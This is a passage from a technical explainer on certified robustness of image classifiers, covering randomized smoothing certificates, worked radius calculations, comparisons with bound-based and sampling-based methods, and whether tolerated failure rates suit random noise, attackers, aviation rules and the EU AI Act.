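can change the smoothed classifier's answer. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. It is 0 when p is 0.5, 1.28 when p is 0.9 and 2.33 when p is 0.99.

Ford and colleagues used the same formula to predict the distance to an ordinary network's nearest failure, but their prediction relies on a flat decision boundary. For the smoothed classifier, the formula gives a guarantee that holds for any base classifier.

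### Why a small change can't overturn the vote

Changing the image by δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. If δ is short compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the vote can't change much. To find out how much, Cohen and colleagues look for the base classifier that loses the most votes, given its value of p. That classifier makes its errors where the shift raises the density of noisy copies by the largest factor. For two Gaussian clouds of equal width, this factor depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of δ, so the worst base classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. (The argument is a version of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about statistical tests.)

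For this worst base classifier, the winning class's share of the vote falls from p to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ),

which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). Any other base classifier with the same p keeps at least this share.

Earlier proofs gave smaller radii for the same vote. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) traces them to differential privacy and to Rényi divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, and credits Cohen and colleagues with the first provably optimal radius. Optimal here means that nobody who knows only p can certify a larger region.

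### A worked certificate

Suppose we want to certify a scanned 3 from MNIST with σ = 0.25 and 99.9% confidence.

1. Run the base classifier on 100 noisy copies and note the most common class, here "3".
2. Run it on 100,000 new copies and count how often it returns "3". Suppose it does so 99,000 times.
3. Find a lower limit for p with the Clopper–Pearson method, which picks the value of p at which a count of 99,000 or more would occur only 0.1% of the time. Here the limit is 0.989.
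4. Calculate the radius: 0.25 × Φ⁻¹(0.989) = 0.25 × 2.29 = 0.57.

If the lower limit is one half or less, the method abstains. *Double Down on Defense* (2026) writes this limit as a quantile of the beta distribution, so the third step needs no search. The second step uses new copies so that the choice of class doesn't bias the count. The procedure took Cohen and colleagues 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds per ImageNet image, with the same numbers of copies and the same confidence.

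The number of copies affects the radius because a smaller sample gives a lower limit for p. If 99% of the copies agree, the results at σ = 0.25 and 99.9% confidence are:

| Noisy copies | Lower limit for p | Certified Euclidean radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.911 | 0.34 |
| 1,000 | 0.976 | 0.49 |
| 10,000 | 0.987 | 0.55 |
| 100,000 | 0.989 | 0.57 |
| Unlimited | 0.990 | 0.58 |

Raising the confidence reduces the radius much less. With 100,000 copies, going from 99.9% to 99.9999% reduces it by less than 1%. Cohen and colleagues likewise found that the confidence level had little effect on the share of ImageNet images they could certify.

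Adding copies increases the certified radius most when the vote is nearly unanimous. If all n copies agree and the permitted chance of error is α, the lower limit for p is α^(1/n). At 99.9% confidence, the certified radius is therefore at most 3.8σ with 100,000 copies and 4.3σ with a million, even if the smoothed classifier gives the same answer everywhere.

### Only the estimate of p can be wrong

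The 99.9% in the example is the confidence that the lower limit for p is correct, not the fraction of perturbations covered. If the samples happen to contain too many 3s, the limit is too high and the radius may be too large. If the limit is correct, no perturbation within the radius changes the vote, even one designed by an attacker with full knowledge of the network. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* describes smoothing as converting a probabilistic separation of classes under noise into a deterministic guarantee over a Euclidean ball.

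In smoothing, the 1% of noisy copies that the base classifier misread are minority votes, not a tolerated failure rate. They reduce the radius without causing any error in the final answer. PROVEN and Anderson and Sojoudi's sampling method would count them as failures of the network.

The guarantee also does not cover the base classifier. In a one-dimensional example from Cohen and colleagues, σ is 1 and the base classifier returns class B between −0.61 and 0.61 and class A everywhere else. At 0, the base classifier returns B, but 54% of noisy copies land outside the interval, so the smoothed classifier returns A. The certificate is correct for the smoothed classifier even though the two classifiers disagree on the unperturbed input.

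Anyone who relies on the certificate therefore has to deploy the vote, which introduces sampling error at prediction time too. In the MNIST example, an attacker could reduce the share voting for "3" to about 61% at a distance of 0.5. The true majority is still "3", but 61 votes out of 100 are too few to establish that at 99.9% confidence, so the prediction procedure would abstain. With 1,000 copies, it would usually return "3". On unperturbed ImageNet images with σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues' procedure abstained 12% of the time with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000.

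### How conservative the radius is

In the one-dimensional example, the formula gives a certified radius of only 0.1 around 0. But moving the input in either direction puts more noisy copies outside the interval, so the smoothed classifier returns A everywhere and its exact radius is infinite. Cohen and colleagues can make the certified radius as small as they like by changing the interval, while the exact radius stays infinite.

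A two-class linear classifier is at the other extreme. Smoothing leaves its answers unchanged, and with the true value of p the formula gives the exact distance to the boundary. Neural networks lie in between. Cullen, Liu and colleagues point out in *Et Tu Certifications* (2024) that an attack on the smoothed classifier can narrow the range.

*Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) reports a considerable remaining gap between the robustness that attacks suggest and what smoothing certifies. The standard formula is already optimal given only p, so closing the gap requires more information. The paper derives a new radius using a limit on how quickly the base classifier's output can change (its Lipschitz constant). The certificate therefore no longer applies to an arbitrary base classifier.

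Part of the gap can come from a simplification in the worked example, which assumes that every copy not classified as "3" votes for the same rival. If q is an upper limit for the strongest rival's share, the full formula is

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)).

With p = 0.6 and no rival above 0.2, the radius is 0.55σ, compared with 0.25σ from the simpler version. With p = 0.99 and q = 0.005, the radius is only about 5% larger.

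Using two shares requires estimating both from the same count. The standard method sets a separate limit for each share and divides the permitted error between them, which is safe but somewhat conservative. Liang (2025), in *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing*, estimates the difference between the shares directly. On CIFAR-10, this raised the percentage of images certified from 77.4% to 78.0% at the smallest radius in the comparison, and from 58.2% to 61.4% at a radius five times as large. The two methods' results converged as the sample grew.

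Liang also reports that the new method certifies 53.8% of images at every larger radius tested, while the standard method certifies none. This is hard to accept, because when all the copies agree, the standard limit for p is already close to the highest any valid method can give. A better interval could therefore extend the maximum radius only slightly.

The choice of σ usually matters more than the choice of interval. A larger σ can certify larger radii, but it hides more of the image. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of images at a radius of 0.5, and accuracy without an attack was 67%. With σ = 1, they certified 12% at a radius of 3.0, and accuracy without an attack was 44%. They trained the base classifiers on noisy images, since a network that has seen only clean ones may not recognise noisy copies. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified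 Robustness* (2026) also describes this training as necessary in practice for useful certificates, and lists the large number of samples as the method's other main limitation.

A different voting rule can enlarge the radius too. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) certifies filters that flag unsafe combinations of text and images. The filter flags an input if the share p of noisy copies judged unsafe exceeds a threshold τ, which can be far below one half. For image noise alone, the radius is σ(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(τ)). If 90% of copies are judged unsafe, lowering τ from 0.5 to 0.1 doubles the radius from 1.28σ to 2.56σ. No perturbation within that radius can get the input past the filter, but a lower threshold also tends to flag more harmless inputs.

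### Converting to the l-infinity norm

Smoothing certifies a Euclidean ball, while most of the experiments with CROWN, PROVEN and PT-LiRPA use l-infinity balls. If each of n inputs changes by ε, the Euclidean length of the change is ε√n. A Euclidean ball of radius R therefore contains an l-infinity ball of radius

R/√n.

Dividing the Euclidean radius of 0.57 from the worked example by √784, or 28, gives 0.020 on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, where √3,072 is about 55, the same radius would become 0.010, which is less than 3 of the 255 brightness steps. Cohen and colleagues illustrate the same relationship on ImageNet, where a Euclidean radius of 1.0 allows a change of 255 steps in one pixel, 25 in each of 100 pixels or 8 in each of 1,000.

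Certifying robustness to a change of 0.1 per pixel on MNIST requires a Euclidean radius of 2.8. With 100,000 noisy copies and 99.9% confidence, σ would have to be at least 0.73 even if the classifier gave every copy the same label, and noise that strong may hide the digit.

The robustness lost in the conversion depends on the classifier. For a linear margin with equal weights on every pixel, nothing is lost, because the nearest failure lies at a corner of the l-infinity ball. If the weights point in a random direction, the converted radius is about 80% of the exact one. If only one pixel has nonzero weight, the converted radius is 1/28 of the exact one on MNIST and 1/55 on CIFAR-10. A larger l-infinity ball would have corners outside the Euclidean ball, and by Cohen and colleagues' optimality result, those corners cannot be certified from p alone.

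### Reading tables that mix the methods

In their comparison of PT-LiRPA with other methods, Marzari and colleagues include a column for randomized smoothing:

| Network | Smoothing radius | Smoothing divided by CROWN | PT-LiRPA divided by smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ReLU, 2 layers of 1,024 | 0.0461 | 1.29 | 1.21 |
| MNIST, ReLU, 3 layers of 1,024 | 0.03452 | 1.11 | 1.93 |
| MNIST, tanh, 2 layers of 1,024 | 0.02301 | 1.26 | 1.28 |
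| MNIST, tanh, 3 layers of 1,024 | 0.01294 | 1.04 | 1.99 |
| MNIST, sigmoid, 4 layers of 1,024 | 0.02439 | 1.23 | 2.26 |
| CIFAR-10, ReLU, 5 layers of 2,048 | 0.00778 | 3.23 | 1.12 |
| CIFAR-10, ReLU, 7 layers of 1,024 | 0.006264 | 3.16 | 0.75 |

They don't state σ, the number of noisy copies or how they converted the radii to the l-infinity norm. Anderson and Sojoudi's experiments allow a rough check. On the two-layer ReLU network, uniform noise of up to 0.607 per pixel (standard deviation 0.35) caused failures at most 0.1% of the time. If Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation causes failures no more often, smoothing certifies a Euclidean radius of 0.35 × 3.09 = 1.08, which converts to an l-infinity radius of 0.039. This is close to the reported 0.0461, so the column almost certainly contains converted radii.

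By the same calculation, the network's resistance to noise supports a radius of 0.607 if one random perturbation in a thousand is allowed to cause a failure, but only about 0.039 if none is, even when the vote replaces the network. This factor of 16 equals the largest gain that tolerating a 0.1% risk can produce for a linear margin on MNIST.

The four radii in a row of Marzari and colleagues' comparison support different claims:

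| Method | Classifier | Failures allowed within the radius | Main way the claim can be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN | Original network | None | Rounding errors |
| PROVEN | Original network | 0.01% of random perturbations | Noise that breaks its assumptions |
| Smoothing | Majority vote over noisy copies | None | An estimate of p that is too high |
| PT-LiRPA | Original network | None, according to its stronger guarantee | Sampled neuron ranges that are too narrow |

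On the seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, smoothing's radius is about a third larger than PT-LiRPA's, 0.006264 against 0.00471. Marzari and colleagues print PT-LiRPA's improvement in this row as "0X", but the ratio of its radius to smoothing's is 0.75. The original network may still be unsafe within 0.006264, because the vote may resist an attack that the original network does not. Smoothing's radius could therefore exceed the original network's exact worst-case radius.

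Smoothing's gain over CROWN can't be split into a relaxation gap and a gain from tolerance, as Anderson and Sojoudi's results can, because that calculation assumes that both radii belong to the same network. The roughly threefold gain on the CIFAR-10 networks may reflect CROWN's loose bounds on the original network, greater robustness in the vote, or both, but none of it comes from accepting failures within the certified ball. A fair comparison would also report the vote's accuracy on unperturbed images, because a vote that returns the same wrong class everywhere would have an unlimited radius.

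## When a tolerated failure rate is a sound standard

Whether a tolerated failure rate is small enough depends on where the perturbations come from. One failure in 10,000 can be a minor nuisance when the perturbations are camera noise, but a certificate that tolerates that rate may give no protection against an attacker.

### What 1 in 10,000 means for three threats

If a camera takes 30 pictures a second, each with fresh random noise, and 1 in 10,000 causes an error, the network misreads a picture about every 5.6 minutes. This rate may be acceptable, because software that follows objects over many pictures can usually ignore a single wrong one. At 1 in 1,000, the rate in Anderson and Sojoudi's main experiments, the network misreads a picture about every 33 seconds.

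This calculation assumes new noise in every frame, but a scratch on the lens is the same in every frame. If each camera in a large fleet has its own fixed pattern of noise, the same certificate allows 1 camera in 10,000 to misclassify a given scene in every frame. The average failure rate is unchanged, but tracking objects over time won't correct that camera's errors.

An attacker who can only try random perturbations needs just one success. If a share η of perturbations fail, the chance of at least one failure in N independent tries is

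1 − (1 − η)^N.

With η at 1 in 10,000, an attacker's chance of at least one success is 1% after 100 tries, about 10% after 1,000 and 63% after 10,000. Keeping that chance to 1% over 10,000 tries requires η to be about 1 in a million. Limiting the number of tries also keeps the chance low, unless the attacker can get around the limit with extra accounts. The attacker may also choose which image to perturb, so the failure rate has to be low for the most vulnerable image available. Weng and colleagues cite an experiment in which random Gaussian noise fooled Google's image-recognition service, and suggest such noise could be a serious attack.

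A limit on the random failure rate gives no protection against an attacker who searches for harmful perturbations instead of drawing them at random. An attacker with access to the network's gradients can compute a harmful direction in one step. One with access only to the scores can change one pixel at a time to measure how much each matters, which takes 785 queries for an MNIST image. If the margin is linear, the next query can be the worst perturbation in the ball. A neural network may need several rounds, but 10,000 queries are enough for 12. Multilevel splitting, which Webb and colleagues use to estimate failure rates, also needs only the scores and produces failing inputs as a by-product.

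*Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) describes a CIFAR-10 network trained to withstand most perturbations of up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps. For 88.55% of test images, the network classified at least 99% of randomly perturbed copies correctly. When a gradient attack chose the perturbation within the same limit, the network classified only 0.71% of the images correctly.

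### Arguments for tolerance and their limits

Some arguments for tolerance begin by ruling the attacker out. Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, propose a standard for non-malicious settings only, and concede that a worst-case requirement might make sense under certain threat models. Their standard compares two inputs, x and x′, drawn from the distribution of real inputs. Among pairs no more than δ apart, the network's outputs must satisfy

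‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ k‖x′ − x‖

with probability at least 1 − η. A small change in the input may then cause only a limited change in the output, except in a share η of cases.

Unlike a certificate for one image, this standard covers the whole range of inputs the network will meet. But it is hard to apply to images, because two independently drawn photographs are almost never within a few brightness steps of each other in every pixel. Mangal and colleagues planned to find the regions where violations might occur and sample mainly from those, but they had not yet tested the method on real networks.

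Webb and colleagues argue more broadly that once a verifier has found one counterexample, a yes-or-no answer doesn't show how robust the network is. A manufacturer comparing two imperfect networks learns only that both failed. A defender of worst-case analysis can reply that the distance to the nearest failure is also a graded measure, by which a network with a radius of 0.06 is better than one with 0.03. Webb and colleagues respond that this distance shows little about how common failures are. The frequency of failures matters for random noise, but an attacker needs only the nearest one.

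Robey and colleagues point out that preparing for the worst case lowers accuracy on ordinary images. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, an ordinary network classified 94.38% of unperturbed images correctly, while one trained against a repeated gradient attack called PGD classified 84.38% correctly. Ten extra errors per hundred images is a large loss for a system that nobody attacks. On MNIST, the same kind of training lowered accuracy by only 0.21 percentage points, so the loss depends on the task.

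They also prove that requiring robustness can add almost no error when a classifier may fail on a small share of perturbations. Their example has two classes of data, each a Gaussian cloud around its own centre. Requiring the best linear classifier to withstand every perturbation of a given Euclidean length raises its error rate, however many inputs there are. If it need only withstand a fixed share, such as 99%, the extra error shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, where d is the number of inputs.

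The extra error shrinks because the requirement becomes weaker. With CIFAR-10's 3,072 input dimensions, a linear classifier can withstand 99% of random perturbations from a Euclidean ball even if an attacker can succeed with a perturbation about 4% of the ball's radius.

### Training for most perturbations

Adversarial training searches for a harmful perturbation of each training image and trains the network on it. Robey and colleagues instead draw random perturbations and train on the worst share of them. With 20 random copies of an image and a tolerated share of 10%, the network in effect learns from the two copies on which it does worst. (In finance, the average loss over such a worst share is the conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR.)

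On CIFAR-10, their network kept 88.55% of images correct at a 1% tolerated risk, compared with 82.90% for the best adversarially trained network. The paper describes the improvement over all other methods as more than six percentage points, but the difference between these figures is 5.65. On MNIST, at radius 0.3, the gain was negligible (98.54% against 98.34% for PGD training). Under attack, the PGD network classified 94.45% of the MNIST images correctly, compared with 26.03% for the network trained on random perturbations.

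These scores are estimates rather than certificates. Mu and Lim criticise them for relying on only 100 draws per image. An image passes the 1% test if at most one draw fails, so an image with a true failure rate of 2% passes about 40% of the time.

*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 training methods across 229 networks and found instead that adversarial training usually protects against random noise better than methods designed for that purpose. The table shows results for one network design on CIFAR-10. The noise goes up to 0.03 per pixel, about the 8 brightness steps that Robey and colleagues used. The attack is C&W, a strong gradient method named after Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner.

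| Training method | Correct without noise | Correct under attack | Initially correct images that pass at 1% risk | All images that pass at 1% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 0.0% | 89.8% | 85.2% |
| Uniform noise | 94.2% | 0.02% | 94.9% | 89.4% |
| CVaR | 89.9% | 0.0% | 92.6% | 83.2% |
| Adversarial, PGD | 83.8% | 49.2% | 98.0% | 82.2% |
| Adversarial, KL-PGD | 87.6% | 47.1% | 98.1% | 85.9% |

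The last column, added here, is the product of the second and fourth. Zhang and colleagues score only the images that a network classifies correctly without noise, which favours adversarial training. When every test image is counted, training on uniform noise scores higher. PGD training then scores 82.2%, almost the same as the 82.32% that Robey and colleagues report. Much of the disagreement between the two papers therefore comes from which images they count.

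Zhang and colleagues regard their choice as a correction. They argue that a network should get no credit for repeating a wrong answer under noise, and they suspect that Robey and colleagues' code gives such credit. The published scores provide no evidence of this, since every one is below the same network's accuracy on unperturbed images, as expected if misclassified images count as failures. Scoring only the initially correct images isolates the effect of noise, but it leaves out the errors that occur without noise, which also affect users.

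Adversarial training does better than noise training on both measures when the noise is much stronger than in training. At 0.12 per pixel, the network trained on uniform noise classified about 66% of all noisy copies correctly, compared with 80% for the PGD-trained network. Adversarial training overtakes noise training somewhere between 0.08 and 0.10. Noise training is therefore a reasonable choice when the noise has a known limit and nobody is attacking, but adversarial training gives more protection if that limit may be wrong.

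Robey and colleagues describe the CVaR method as needing considerably less computation than adversarial training, but in the benchmark it took 61 seconds per pass through the data, compared with 22 to 36 seconds for the adversarial methods. Its apparent resistance to attack also depended on which attack was used. The CVaR network classified 33% of images correctly under a 20-step PGD attack and none under the C&W attack.

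### When the noise model is wrong

Every failure rate depends on a chosen distribution of perturbations. Weng and colleagues present their method as suitable when something is already known about the noise. Mangal and colleagues expect the true distribution to be unknown in most cases, and propose using a standard one, which may still give useful information.

The wrong choice can make a certificate meaningless. Take a linear margin that depends equally on all 784 pixels of an MNIST image, and set the radius so that independent uniform noise causes failure once in 10,000 draws. Other kinds of noise with the same limit per pixel then fail at these rates:

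| Noise within the same limit | Share of perturbations that fail |
|---|---|
| Uniform, independent in each pixel | 0.01% |
| Largest change up or down at random, independent in each pixel | 1.6% |
| Uniform, shared within blocks of 4 by 4 pixels | 18% |
| Uniform, shared by the whole image | 46% |

In the last row, which resembles a change in lighting, nearly every shift in the harmful direction causes an error. PROVEN's Hoeffding formula would give a smaller radius that also covers the second row, but not the shared noise in the last two rows. A sampled certificate covers only the kind of noise sampled.

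Control engineers have a partial justification for choosing uniform noise. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis* describes a result that Barmish, Lagoa and Tempo proved for noise whose density depends only on the noise's size and never increases with it. Drawing such noise is equivalent to picking a radius at random and then drawing uniformly from the ball of that radius, so its failure rate is an average of the uniform failure rates at different radii. If none of those rates exceeds η, the failure rate of this noise doesn't either.

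Uniform noise is a cautious choice within this family if the failure rate also stays low at every smaller radius. In the l-infinity norm, a perturbation's size is its largest change to any pixel, and all perturbations of the same size must be equally likely. The last three rows of the table don't meet that condition, and neither do many natural disturbances, such as glare.

PRBench includes a limited test of a mismatch in noise distribution. The network trained on uniform noise classified 70.5% of noisy copies correctly under uniform noise at 0.12, but only 49.3% under Gaussian noise at the same nominal setting. The PGD-trained network fell only from 94.9% to 91.5%. These figures cover only images that were classified correctly without noise. The two settings may differ in overall strength, so the shape of the distribution may not account for all of the fall. The comparison does not cover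 noise that changes neighbouring pixels together.

A better approach is to record a sensor's noise and sample from those recordings. Webb and colleagues' method accepts any distribution, and they suggest that users could also give more weight to the most damaging failures. This would measure weighted risk instead of a plain error rate.

### The dispute in control engineering

Xinjia Chen, Jorge Aravena and Kemin Zhou argued in *Risk Analysis in Robust Control* that a worst-case design can be more dangerous than one that accepts some risk from the start, because worst-case guarantees do not extend beyond the ball.

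One study compared two controllers for a machine with two uncertain parameters, p and q. The expected values are −10 for p and 20 for q, and the designer allows for each parameter to differ from its expected value by up to 17. Controller A keeps the machine stable for every combination in this range. Controller B fails for about 0.02% of the combinations, so a designer who judges by the worst case would choose A.

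Suppose, however, that p and q follow normal distributions with standard deviations of 10 and 5. The designer's range then covers only 91% of cases. Controller A makes the machine unstable 2.3% of the time, 112 times as often as controller B. A fails whenever p reaches 10, only two standard deviations above its mean. B fails when p reaches 2q, which requires an unusually high p, an unusually low q or some combination of the two. In a second example, the worst-case controller is about 22,000 times as risky.

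The examples depend on a narrow choice of deviation range. By the paper's formulas, A is stable for every deviation up to 17.5 and B for every deviation up to 16.7. If the designer had allowed deviations up to 16.5, both controllers would have passed the worst-case test. This weakens the claim that worst-case design led to the wrong choice, but it supports the point that two designs with almost the same worst-case margin can have very different failure rates.

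In Ford and colleagues' experiments, the adversarially trained MNIST network withstood small attacks far better than an ordinary network, but did worse in heavy Gaussian noise. A certificate for radius 0.1 also gives no guarantee at 0.11, and designers rarely know how often real disturbances exceed the radius they chose.

The size of the advantage, a factor of 112, doesn't carry over to network certificates. It depends on a known distribution for p and q, although the engineers' argument starts from the difficulty of modelling uncertainty. Their example also compares two different controllers, whereas worst-case and probabilistic certificates can describe the same network, and choosing the probabilistic one doesn't make that network safer.

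Training methods are a closer parallel because they produce different networks. PRBench's CIFAR-10 results mostly support the opposite conclusion, since adversarial training held up better when noise exceeded the training radius. Also, no one chooses a machine's parameters to make controller B fail, as an attacker would.

### Failure rates in safety rules

Aviation rules show how small a tolerated risk may have to be. Under US and European guidance for large aircraft, a catastrophic failure must be extremely improbable, which means an average probability of about one in a billion or less per flight hour. The European rules also require that no single failure can cause a catastrophe.

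The certificates discussed here give failure rates per perturbed input, so comparing them with the aviation limit requires converting to failures per hour. A camera at 30 frames a second produces 108,000 frames an hour. A failure rate of 1 in 10,000 frames gives about 11 wrong frames an hour, and 1 in 1,000 gives 108. If a single wrong frame could cause a catastrophe, meeting the aviation limit would require a rate of about 1 in 100 trillion frames, about ten billion times lower than PROVEN's 1 in 10,000.

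Sampling can't establish such a rate in practice, since it would take more than 10^15 draws for each radius. For a linear margin with 784 equal weights, PROVEN's formula would still guarantee a radius 3.5 times the exact worst-case one, but only if its assumptions about the noise held almost without exception. If the noise violated them in even one frame in a billion, those frames could cause far more failures than the limit allows.

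A well-designed system wouldn't let one frame cause a catastrophe. Suppose it acts on an error only after four wrong frames in a row, and each frame fails independently once in 10,000 times. Such a run would occur about once in 90 billion hours, well within the aviation limit. A run of three would occur about once in 9 million hours, which is too often. These figures hold only if frames fail independently. A scratched lens or steady glare may cause hundreds of failures in a row, and a certificate for single images doesn't measure that risk.

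Article 9 of the European Union's AI Act requires that the residual risk from each hazard, and from a high-risk AI system overall, be judged acceptable, but the Act sets no numerical limit. Risk is broader here than in a probabilistic certificate, because the Act defines it by both the probability of harm and its severity. Article 9 also requires testing against metrics and probabilistic thresholds set in advance and suited to the system's purpose. A certified failure rate could supply part of the evidence that a system meets these requirements if the noise model matched the conditions of use, but someone would still have to justify the threshold.

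Article 15, which covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, calls for measures, where appropriate, against inputs designed to make a model err. A low failure rate under random noise is not evidence that a system can resist such inputs.
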